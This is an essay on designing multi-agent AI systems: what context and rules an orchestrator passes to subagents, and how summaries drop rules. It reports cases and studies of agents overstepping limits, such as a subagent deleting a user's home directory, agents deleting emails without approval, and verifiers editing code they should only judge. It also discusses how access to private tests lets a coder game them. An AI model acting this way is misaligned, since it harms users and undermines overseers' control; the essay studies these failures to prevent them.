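### Several contributors and one writer

Ten months later, Yan revised the advice in *Multi-Agents* (2026). Models had become better at using tools and at telling collaborators what they need to know, and Cognition was running multi-agent systems in its products. Yan still saw little real use of agents that write in parallel. In the arrangement that worked, several agents contributed ideas or criticism while only one made changes.

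Different agents needed different amounts of history. Cognition's review agent worked best when it shared no context with Devin, the agent that had written the code. Yan says this is partly because a reviewer that hasn't read the user's request has to reason from the code itself, and can question a mistake in the request, such as a call for an insecure design. Yan also credits the reviewer's short context, since the programming agent may have accumulated hours of material. The reviewer found an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin proposed, and about 58% of them were severe. Yan gives no bug count for a reviewer that shared the history, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

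Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also recommends a fresh context when unbiased analysis matters. Soldani warns that a casually created subagent may inherit the conversation it was supposed to audit.

By contrast, when Cognition let a cheaper model doing the work consult a stronger one, it found it best to give the stronger model a copy of the full context, because the cheaper model might leave out something important. The first cheap model Cognition tried was too weak to consult the stronger one at the right times, but the arrangement worked well between strong models from different developers.

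A reviewer that hasn't seen the history may recommend something the user has forbidden. Yan therefore has the programming agent, which both knows the user's instructions and has the power to act, filter the reviewer's findings against those instructions. Yan considers this step essential to avoid disobeying the user.

In the recall, this would mean that only the orchestrator sends outgoing messages. A subagent would compare the addresses with past delivery records and return the doubtful ones. The orchestrator, which has read what the user said about consent, would then decide whether to test those addresses by email. It may still get this wrong, but it will apply the same reading of the rule to the toaster customer. The drawback is that every outgoing message has to wait for one agent.

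### What the history costs

The best-known complaints that passing on the full history uses too many tokens come from Codex users. Vaughan reports a session in which a main agent and seven descendants used 380.9 million tokens, with the descendants repeatedly processing a growing history. In the forum thread, a user ran 360 subagents overnight from an old, long conversation, while the user's wife ran 352 from a new session with the same setup. The first run consumed 2.6 times as much as the second. This is one comparison between two machines, but the longer history plausibly explains the difference, because other users found in the source code that a subagent inherits the full conversation unless the orchestrator requests less.

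Anthropic states that a fork in Claude Code costs less than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same context. The fork can use the prompt cache, which stores the results of processing text so that a later request beginning with the same text is cheaper.

The two accounts are compatible because the answer depends on how much of the history a task needs. Suppose the history is *H* tokens long, a cached token costs a fraction *c* of the full price, and the subagent calls the model *n* times, processing all the earlier text each time. The history in a fork then costs *ncH*. If a fresh subagent has to read *R* tokens to catch up, those tokens are charged once at full price and *n* − 1 times at the cached price, which comes to *R*(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*). The fork is cheaper when *R*/*H* is greater than *nc*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

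If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, a fork making a single call is cheaper than a fresh subagent whenever the task needs more than 10% of the history. With 20 calls, the fork is cheaper only if the task needs more than about 69%. Counting the effort a fresh subagent spends looking for what it needs would shift the comparison somewhat towards the fork. Cleaning a contact list takes many calls and needs almost none of a long conversation about kettles, so a fresh subagent with a short brief is cheaper for that task.

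The subagent does need the rule about legal and the user's reason for it, but those might come to only fifty words, which would barely lengthen a brief. Sending the whole history to convey them makes sense mainly when the orchestrator can't tell which parts the subagent will need.

### What happens to the rules

A full history keeps the rule, the reason for it and anything the user said later about an exception. Apart from cost, the main objection is that a model may use this material poorly. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes the risks of "context pollution", where noisy intermediate output buries useful information, and "context rot", where performance declines as less relevant details fill the conversation. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes asking an orchestrator to check on its subagents, which pulled tens of thousands of tokens of raw transcript into the main conversation,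 where they stayed for every later decision. Garg argues that a larger context window wouldn't help because it only leaves more room for noise. The account rests largely on one session and concerns performance in general. Still, the kettle rule is a single sentence, and a fork of such a conversation would have to find it in the transcript and recognise that it applies to a test email.

The full history can also mislead a subagent about which agent a rule applies to, even when the subagent has the rule's exact wording. Trellis, a workflow tool for programming agents, had an instruction in its AGENTS.md file to wait for any subagents one has started. In Codex, a subagent that inherited the conversation could see that its parent had started subagents, apply the instruction to itself, and wait up to eight minutes for its own work to finish. Trellis's remedy was to start subagents without any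 history. In a related case, Codex developer jif-oai's *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints* added separate guidance for main agents and subagents, because forks could otherwise see stale or conflicting instructions meant for the parent.

The kettle conversation could easily contain such a sentence. If the user writes, "Once legal signs off, send the notice to everyone on the list", the instruction is for the orchestrator. But ten forks would all inherit it, and if the conversation already includes the sign-off, each could conclude that it should send the notice.

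Some material should not go to a subagent at all. If the regulator must hear about the fault first, a subagent told only that it has some addresses to check can't reveal the fault to a retailer. A fork knows about the fault, and probably about legal's advice too, so it has to keep the secret.

A short brief avoids these problems, but it depends entirely on the orchestrator's judgment, which is far from reliable. (The next section covers measured errors.) Yan found that orchestrators act as if subagents share their state when they don't. An orchestrator might write, "Check the addresses, and keep to what we agreed about contacting people," to a subagent that hasn't seen the agreement. Nous Research gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad brief for the same reason: the subagent can't tell which error is meant.

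Often nobody reads the brief before the subagent acts on it. Docker Agent approves every delegation automatically. In OpenAI's API, the developer's records contain the brief only in encrypted form, so the developer can't compare it with what the user said. When a subagent in such a system breaks a rule, it may be hard to tell whether the orchestrator left the rule out or the subagent misread it.

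Neither a brief nor a fork includes anything the user says after the subagent starts. If the user adds, "And that includes retailers", five minutes later, the orchestrator has to realise that the new rule affects work already under way and message the subagent. Claude Code and OpenAI's API both allow this, and a Claude Code subagent treats a message from the agent that started it as a normal instruction about the task.

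### Matching the design to the work

A brief suits work that is self-contained and read-only, because a misread rule then produces a poor result that the orchestrator can reject. "Read-only" must mean that the subagent can't send anything out. Phoning a retailer to ask how many kettles it sold only gathers information, but if the regulator must hear first, that call is what the user wanted to prevent. A brief also suits work that calls for secrecy or independence. A subagent checking compliance with the kettle rule needs the rule and the user's reason to recognise a violation, but it doesn't need the orchestrator's arguments for why a test email would be fine.

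Irreversible actions are best left to the agent that has the conversation. If the orchestrator has to delegate one, a fork is usually safer than a brief, as long as the request states which of the user's instructions the fork is now responsible for. In Claude Code, a fork also runs on its parent's model, and Codex requires the same of a subagent with the full history. This removes one source of disagreement, since models from different developers often interpret the same text differently. But a company that wants to use cheaper models for subagents will generally have to rely on briefs or partial histories.

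Project files can miss rules that the user states late in a conversation, because someone probably wrote the files before the conversation began. A fork started after the user states a rule will inherit it, and so will a subagent that receives only recent messages. Codex offers this second approach as an option, and Hermes's review command uses it, passing on the last ten messages between user and agent. But a subagent that receives only recent messages misses whatever the user explained at the start. In the kettle recall, the last ten messages might include the rule but not the email about consent, so the subagent would again have to guess the reason for the rule.

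When many subagents need the same rule from late in the conversation, the orchestrator can write it in a shared file and name that file in every brief, instead of rewording the rule each time. If the conversation is still short, the orchestrator may as well pass on all of it, since it takes few tokens and the rule is easy to find. For a single contact-list subagent and a conversation several hours long, it is better to write a brief that quotes the user's sentence and gives the reason for it, and to give the subagent no email account.

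## Choosing which facts and rules each subagent needs

By the time an orchestrator divides up a recall, the user may have given it a dozen rules, some in project files and some in passing, and most of them will matter to only some of the subagents. The orchestrator shouldn't copy them all into every brief, because models follow a long list of requirements less reliably than a short one, and some subagents shouldn't see some of the material.

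### Start with what the subagent can do

The orchestrator can start by listing the rules in force, leaving out any that the user has withdrawn. For each subagent, it then lists the actions that the subagent's tools and permissions allow, and checks each rule to see whether any of those actions could break it. If so, it includes the rule in the brief, along with the facts the subagent needs to apply it, such as whether legal has replied. The list of actions can go in the brief too, since Soldani advises stating the allowed tools and actions in every brief.

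A subagent needs the rules that cover whatever its tools let it do, even if its task doesn't require those actions. For example, a subagent cleaning a contact list doesn't need to contact anyone, but if it has an email account it can send email, so it needs the rule about contacting customers. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this mismatch between task and tools with 600 office tasks. In one, an agent whose job is to draft a referral letter also has the tool that faxes it, although the user has reserved that step for approval. None of the tasks contained an attack or a trick. On average across five models, agents working alone took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for systems in which a supervisor delegated the work.

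Xu and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. The task gave no reason to mention the home directory in the subagent's brief, but someone choosing rules by available actions rather than by task would have noticed that the subagent could delete anything on the disk.

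### Two briefs for the kettle recall

Suppose the user has now given four rules: the one about legal, "Keep customer data on our own servers", "Don't say what caused the fault until the lab has reported" and "Use British spelling in anything we publish". One subagent checks the contact list, using the customer database, an email account, a phone line and a web browser. Another writes the recall notice in an editor that can also publish pages on the company's website.

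| Rule | Brief for checking the contact list | Brief for writing the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Don't contact customers until legal has signed off | Include: it can email and phone | Include: it can publish the notice, and customers read the website |
| Keep customer data on our own servers | Include: it could paste addresses into an online checking service | Leave out: it has no customer data |
| Don't say what caused the fault until the lab has reported | Leave out, if nobody tells it the suspected cause | Include: a recall notice describes the fault |
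| Use British spelling in anything we publish | Leave out: it publishes nothing | Include |

The orchestrator has reason to include the rule about legal in the second brief, because publishing a web page might count as "contact" even though writing a notice doesn't. It is only deciding whether the subagent should see the rule, so any reading the user might plausibly have had in mind is enough to include it. Alternatively, the orchestrator could give the writer an editing tool that can't publish, and then leave the rule out because it wouldn't apply to anything the writer could do.

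The two subagents also need different facts. Both need to know that legal hasn't replied. The list checker also needs to know that some entries on the list are retailers, and which machines count as the company's own. The writer needs the batch numbers, the date when the lab expects to report, and whether the public can see a saved draft. The list checker doesn't need to know the suspected cause, and if it isn't told the cause, it doesn't need the rule about it either.

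### How well models divide up information

Left to themselves, many models are bad at choosing which facts and rules to give each subagent. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 commercial models on 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and a shuffled list of 7 to 13 pieces of information. One piece in each list was a distractor, such as advice on naming the tags in a prompt, which might help the model write briefs but is no use to the subagents that read them. The researchers had worked out in advance what each role should get under a "need-only" rule, which gives a role exactly what it needs to do its stated job.

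In one scenario, a theorist analyses a mathematical problem while a coder writes a program to solve it. Each has a reviewer, and a dispatcher alternates between the two pairs in a loop. Of the twelve useful pieces of information, the theorist should get five, including a set of theoretical tools. The dispatcher should get only the instructions for running the loop.

Each model did every scenario in two formats. In one, it listed which pieces each role should receive. In the other, it wrote the briefs, and a program checked them for phrases that distinguish each piece from the others. The program agreed with human labels on 712 of 716 samples. A model passed a scenario only if every role got everything it needed and nothing else. The mean pass rate was 17.2%.

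| Model | Assigning pieces to roles | Writing the briefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 13.9% |

The strict scoring makes most models look worse than they are at individual decisions. When assigning pieces, Opus 4.8 gave roles 95.3% of what they needed, and 94.3% of what it gave them was needed, yet it passed only 17.7% of the time. A scenario with five roles and twelve pieces requires 60 decisions. A model that got each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 0.97<sup>60</sup>, or about 16%, of such scenarios, and even at 99% it would pass only 55%. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense if a single leak exposes a secret, but it is too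 harsh if the extra pieces are only clutter.

The ranking doesn't follow general ability or release date, since GPT-5.5 beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin. A model that can identify what a role needs may also still write a poor brief. GPT-5.4 passed a quarter of the scenarios when it only had to list assignments, but almost none when it had to write the briefs. Much of that drop probably comes from the distractor, which GPT-5.4 assigned to about 0.5 roles per scenario in its lists but copied into about 1.7 briefs per scenario.

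### How the briefs went wrong

When assigning pieces, models gave out an average of 2.2 surplus pieces per scenario, which Sun and colleagues report as a leakage rate of 217.9%. About a third of the surplus pieces were the distractor, and the rest belonged to other roles. GPT-5.5 almost never passed on the distractor but still misplaced about one piece for every two scenarios.

Models also left out background that several roles shared. On average across 27 of the models, it was missing for the roles that produce work (the "actors") in 12.1% to 38.7% of cases and for reviewers in 17.3% to 44.9%, depending on how the scenario arranged the roles. Sun and colleagues suggest that shared background is easy to mishandle because it isn't relevant only to the role whose task looks closest to it. The rule about legal is similar, since not contacting customers isn't any one subagent's job. An orchestrator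 that matches each rule to a single subagent might give this one only to the agent that will send the notice. It can avoid this by going through the whole list of rules for every subagent.

Another failure was confusion about who owns which file. In one arrangement, planners write PLAN.md and coders write SOLUTION.md, and models sometimes sent the instructions for one file to the agents responsible for the other. They sent two nearly identical handoff instructions to a role that shouldn't have had them 23.7% and 26.6% of the time. An explicit record of ownership should help. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing computer-checked proofs, where the orchestrator assigns each subagent one set of files to edit and another to read as background. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, require a subagent that delegates further to declare both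 the work it is handing over and the work it is keeping. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the delegation. They introduced this rule to stop agents from delegating the same job forever, but it also creates a written record of how the work is divided.

Sun and colleagues describe models putting the instruction to read a file inside the file itself, where the subagent couldn't see it in time. The same could easily happen in the recall if a file of rules began "Read this before contacting anyone" and the brief never mentioned the file.

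The last failure is prohibiting an action the subagent would never have considered, which only brings the action to mind. Sun and colleagues give no rate for this, but studies of word choice suggest that the risk is real. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that an instruction not to mention something made the forbidden idea rebound, more strongly when a long or related text followed the instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that models often produce the word they were told to avoid. These results are only suggestive, because carrying out an action takes a tool and usually several steps, which makes it much harder than producing a word.

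They do support choosing each subagent's rules according to the actions it can take. A subagent that checks a list and has an email account may well come up with the idea of sending test emails on its own, so a rule against it is worth including. A subagent that writes notices and has no phone doesn't need a rule against calling retailers.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Sun and colleagues scored briefs but never ran the subagents, so their results don't show how often a bad brief leads to a bad action. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They checked whether the user's limit was still intact when it reached the agent that acted on it, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, as supervisor, often lost it. When the subagents were also GPT-5.6 Sol, they took unauthorised actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When the subagents were the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, they did so in 24.9%. A company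 could therefore omit a rule for months and notice only after switching to cheaper subagents.

Including a detail doesn't guarantee that it affects the work. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a planner read the full requirements of a programming task and passed what mattered to an executor, which saw only a brief. Of the terms critical to the requirements, 79% appeared in the planner's messages and 24% in the executor's tool calls and their results. A term can influence work without appearing in it, so 24% is a lower bound. *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalyses some of these runs, found that the planner was still useful, since removing it lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points.

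The scoring could also miss a good paraphrase, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because a written brief counted as including a piece only if it contained at least 70% of the piece's distinctive phrasing.

The need-only rule is also hard to apply. In the mathematical scenario, the coder gets an instruction to keep the solution file lean but the code reviewer doesn't, though a reviewer could reasonably want to check that the file is lean. Telling the theorist what its reviewer will look for counts as a leak, even though human authors often see the review criteria before they start. The five researchers checked these decisions only among themselves.

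The reason for a rule is especially hard to classify, because a subagent needs it only if a borderline case comes up, and nobody knows whether one will when the brief is written. Someone who applied the need-only rule strictly could cut every reason, and the kettle subagent would again have to guess about test emails. An agent may therefore score low on this benchmark partly because it shared information that would have helped.

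Sun and colleagues tried a remedy similar to the procedure above, telling three small models to list what each subagent needed, and why, before writing the briefs. Pass rates stayed below 3%. One model leaked the distractor far less, but the other two leaked it more. Models that weak had little chance of passing with any method, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones, but it does show that making a list is not enough in itself. A single worked example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 points on ten two-role scenarios but did little or nothing when there were five roles.

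### Facts the orchestrator makes up

Besides choosing from what they know, orchestrators add details of their own, some of which are false. *Lost in Delegation* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model looked up simple facts: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' growth rates and the launch years of products. Some of the facts were old enough for the models to have learned them in training, and others were too recent.

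Each model was tested in four setups: answering from memory, searching the web itself, delegating every item to a copy of itself that could search, and delegating only the items it couldn't answer from memory. When it delegated, the orchestrator couldn't search and received only its copies' final answers. For older facts, searching alone and delegating everything were both 77% accurate. For recent facts, searching alone was 75% accurate and delegating everything was 66% accurate.

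False assumptions were one cause of the difference. The user's request gave only the titles of the books, but GPT-5 usually added what kind of work each title was. When it delegated everything, these additions were right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for books from 2026. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, but the user had asked about the novel.

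Evidence against a false assumption didn't always correct it. GPT-5 described *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, as a film. The subagent came across evidence of the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer.

Single agents had some of these faults too. They added wrong details to their searches, though less often, and repeated searches almost word for word in 7% of consecutive pairs, compared with 11% under delegation. They also ran into blocked web pages, but got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 52% to 54% under delegation. An agent working alone can see its own guess beside the evidence and drop it, whereas a subagent receives the guess as part of its instructions.

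Forbidding orchestrators to add anything would also block useful additions. In another case, the orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. The problem is that the subagent can't tell the user's words from the orchestrator's guesses.

The experiment tested factual questions, but an orchestrator can alter a rule in the same way. If it writes "Don't email kettle owners until legal has signed off", it has guessed that "contact" means email and that "customers" means owners. The subagent can obey that sentence exactly and still phone a retailer. It would be safer to quote the user and then add, "I think this includes retailers, but the user didn't say so." *Lost in Delegation* doesn't test whether such labels help, though they add only a few words.

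### Too little or too much

Models differ in whether they tend to share too little or too much. When assigning pieces of information to roles in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out 36% of what the roles needed but gave them almost nothing extra. Grok 4.20 left out only 8%, but 23% of what it gave them was unnecessary. Telling both models to "share less" would help Grok and harm Gemini.

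*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of passing context to subagents on 50 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. Subagents averaged 86% when they got only an instruction, 84% when they inherited everything, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what to pass on. (The scores given for each difficulty level work out to 84%, 84% and 92%.) Selection therefore won by four to six questions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the questions tested whether subagents found answers, not whether they followed rules.

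In practice, a missing piece of information and a surplus one are rarely equally bad, although the benchmark counts them that way. Let *p* be the chance that a subagent meets a case where a piece matters, *L* the harm if it lacks the piece in that case, and *c* the harm from including it. The piece is worth including when *pL* is greater than *c*. For a one-sentence rule, *c* is a few tokens and a little distraction, so even a 2% chance of preventing an email that can't be unsent would usually justify including the rule. These small harms add up, so the orchestrator should still leave out rules that the subagent has no means of breaking.

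For some material, *c* is large even when the text is short. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coder who should see the public tests for a program but not the private ones, which belong to the reviewer. A coder given the private tests could write code that passes them without solving the problem, so passing them would be little evidence that the program works. Because the coder would find those tests extremely useful, the orchestrator can't decide what to share by usefulness alone. It also has to consider whether the material would let the subagent defeat a check or reveal a secret.

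Leaving the tests out of the brief achieves little if the coder can open the test file. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles existed only in their prompts with teams in which software enforced the roles by giving each agent its own files and tools. Verifiers, who were supposed to judge the code without changing it, tried to edit it 256 times in the prompt-only teams and 72 times in the software-enforced teams. Both kinds of team passed about equally often, so the results alone would not have revealed this difference.

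In the kettle recall, explaining the rule may itself give away the secret, if the reason is that the regulator must hear of the fault first. The orchestrator can instead give the list checker a stricter rule that needs no explanation, such as "Write to nobody outside the company, and return any address you can't check", and take away its phone. This also rules out the harmless test email, because a subagent that doesn't know the secret can't work out which messages would reveal it.

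## Keeping rules intact through summaries and repeated handoffs

An orchestrator can pass on only the rules it still has. On a long job, the software around it may have replaced the early conversation with a summary before the orchestrator writes its last brief. If the summary leaves out the rule about legal, no later subagent will receive it unless a copy exists elsewhere.

### How compaction works

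Developers call this replacement "compaction". The software counts the tokens in the agent's context window. When the count gets close to the limit, often at 90% to 95% of the window, the software has a model, usually the one doing the work, summarise the job so far. The software then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and sometimes the last few messages, and the agent carries on from there.

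At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary and whatever has happened since, but it can no longer see the user's original message. If a summary omits a rule, that rule stays lost unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

Suppose the kettle user states the rule at ten and the orchestrator's context fills up at noon. The summary might record which batches are faulty, how much of the contact list is clean and who is drafting the notice, but omit the rule. An orchestrator working from that summary would understand the job well and have no reason to suspect that a rule was missing.

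The orchestrator also compresses when it writes a brief, reducing hours of conversation to a few lines. If the job is long, the software may compact the subagent's context too. The kettle rule could then be compressed three times before anyone decides whether to send a test email.

Most of the evidence concerns a single agent summarising its own history, so applying it to briefs is an inference. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) draw the same inference in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, warning that a planner that summarises before it delegates will inherit the summary's losses. Briefs could preserve rules better or worse than summaries do. An orchestrator keeps its own context after writing a brief, so it can still correct an omission, but it has more reason to leave things out because the brief is for a narrower job.

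### What summaries leave out

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic measurements. In one of its benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The prompt gives three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message, so after a compaction the agent has them only if the summary restates them.

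On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average and never lacked all three. Those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73, with 80% containing none of the rules. The two GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably wrote most of the late summaries. Some of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may therefore reflect the mix of models rather than further loss within each run.

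The problem barely showed in task scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the software compacted their contexts early or late. An agent can learn what it has already built by reading its own files, but those files don't contain the rule to stay off the internet.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. They used a model to find 269 instructions that still applied when a compaction occurred, and to check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81%. They lost 6.2% of feature requirements, such as showing a warning under a certain condition, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope limits, such as "don't touch X". When a second, stricter model did the judging, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the broad pattern was the same.

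The kettle rule is the kind that tends to get lost in summaries. It limits how the agent may work but adds nothing to the contact list or the recall notice. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do.

### Why another test found only 17%

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from its test suite, CONPACT. The researchers took long records of chats, tool use and web research and added a single rule to the user's first message, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them. After they compacted each record, the rule was still there in only 17% of cases on average.

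Much of the difference from 81% comes from which methods that average includes. Two of them don't use a language model to summarise (one keeps only the last five turns), and they kept almost none of the rules. The open-weight models that wrote summaries averaged about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50%, though its results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material and the summarising prompt.

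The task was also harder. Each rule appeared once, at the start of roughly 100,000 tokens of unrelated material (220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini). At the 100,000-token length, the compactors shrank the text about 182-fold. A rule's position also made a large difference. With one prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the start of the tool-use records, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last user message. When the records were only 10,000 tokens long, retention (the share of rules still present in the summary) reached about 90%.

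The two figures also cover different kinds of instruction. The 81% includes many feature requirements, which summaries rarely lose, while CONPACT tests only rules about how the assistant should behave. It is fairer to compare CONPACT's result with the survival rate for process instructions in the real sessions, which was about 64%.

Artificial planting doesn't explain everything, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that people had written in real GitHub issues, using the records of agents that had worked on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these rules. GPT-5.4-mini was not in that test, so weak summarisers and heavy compression are more likely causes. For an orchestrator running on a strong commercial model, the real sessions are probably the better guide. The 17% is still a useful warning about a rule that the user mentions once, early in a conversation that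 then moves to other things.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

In February 2026, an executive in charge of AI alignment at Meta reported that an agent had begun deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". When the agent's context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user said something like "keep going" but never approved a deletion.

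In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule. These percentages are less certain than the number of sessions suggests, because the 100 sessions shared only 20 summaries, each continued five times. Restating the rule after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so some agents broke a rule they had in context. The next section discusses this problem.

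In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a similar comparison on seven models with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each agent received a company policy, did some harmless work, and then got a request that the policy forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. No model broke the policy while it could see the full history. After the history was compacted once, the models broke the policy in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a sample of 81 episodes, agents never broke the policy when the summary kept it, but broke it 40% of the time when the summary left it out.

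The summaries in that benchmark were short by design. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of policies that survived fell from 88% to 23% and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A brief of a few lines is much closer to 15 words than to 300.

The inbox experiment doesn't fully separate the loss of the rule from the other effects of shortening a history, but Chen did so for GLM-5.1. The model broke the policy 60% of the time when a test summary left it out, and never when the same summary included it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of this kind. In one of its simulated tasks, an agent restoring a failing production service may prepare to roll the software back to an earlier version, but must wait for the release owner's approval before rolling it back. Across four tasks and five models, agents took a forbidden action in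 87 of 100 runs with a summary that left out the rules, compared with none of 100 with a summary that kept them and none of 100 with the full history.

The researchers removed the rules on purpose and chose tasks that had already produced many violations. The 87% therefore shows what can happen when a summary omits rules, not how often summaries omit them. The comparison does show that a shorter text is safe if it contains the right sentences. In another experiment, Ying and colleagues removed the rules but gave the agent no way to carry out the forbidden action, and they found no violations in 300 runs. This is another reason not to give the contact-list subagent an email account.

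The effect is harder to detect in ordinary work. In the real coding sessions, half of the instructions that summaries dropped never became relevant again. Among instructions that did become relevant, agents broke 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%), a difference that could easily be chance. On ProgramBench, 10 of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule had done so before any compaction. Experiments that always present a forbidden request make a missing rule look more dangerous than it usually is. The kettle subagent's situation is closer to those experiments, though, because old addresses make a test email an obvious next step.

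### The writer matters more than the reader

Copying a rule matters less when models tend to follow it anyway. In ConstraintRot, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by 6 points. A subagent that is given neither kind of rule may still refuse to publish customers' bank details, but its training gives it no reason to know that legal must approve a message first.

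Chen then tested whether rule-breaking depended more on the model that wrote the summary or the model that acted on it. Each of three models acted on summaries written by itself and by the other two, using the five organisation-specific rules. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
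|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looked very reliable when it read its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half of its runs when it read another model's. Averaged across the table, the violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on which model wrote the summary, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model read it. A cautious subagent can only partly make up for a poor brief, though Claude broke the rule far less often than DeepSeek did when both read DeepSeek's summaries.

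By the same reasoning, a company that can afford only one strong model should probably use it for the orchestrator. It should also check which model writes the orchestrator's summaries, because some software lets a cheaper model write them. When Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's barely changed. The test measured task performance, not rule-keeping, but it shows that a cheap summariser that works for one agent may not work for another.

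### Rules that come back reworded

A summary can also keep a rule but change its meaning. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) traced 35 failed runs by an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna on everyday app tasks. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in a summary. In 15 of those 29, the entry had restated the task with a different meaning.

One user had asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do item to send the friend the list of movies. The agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The software never compacted the user's original instruction, so it was in the agent's context the whole time. Keeping the exact words is therefore not enough if a summary beside them simplifies the instruction.

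A summary could easily distort the kettle rule in the same way. It might say, "Next step: email the recall notice once legal approves it." Someone checking for the rule might well count it as preserved, since the summary still mentions legal's approval. But the summary narrows "contact" to the recall notice, so a subagent that reads it has no reason to hold back a test email.

Automatic checks can miss such changes. When Zerhoudi and colleagues asked people to recheck a sample of compacted rules, the share judged intact under one crude method fell from 71% to 41%. Many of the disagreements were over rules that kept their key words but became weaker, for instance by losing a qualifier.

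Developers' prompts are part of the cause. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 requested decisions or next steps, which makes each summary partly a new interpretation of the job. Summaries contained an average of about four entries about decisions or open tasks that had no basis in any tool output or earlier summary. Some of these were probably harmless restatements of the user's request, which didn't count as a basis. Only about a fifth of the unsupported entries reappeared in the next summary, so the model was mostly writing new ones each time, and a faithful summary doesn't guarantee that later ones will be faithful.

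Recent changes may also lose influence when they are summarised. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's likely next actions differed from those it would take with the full history. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the difference was 0.15 when recent events stayed in the context word for word, 0.23 when they were summarised and 0.29 when they were missing. The experiment tested app tasks, not rules, but a similar problem could affect rules. If the kettle user adds "and that includes retailers" just before a compaction, the orchestrator may give the addition too little weight even if the summary mentions it.

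### Losses over several handoffs

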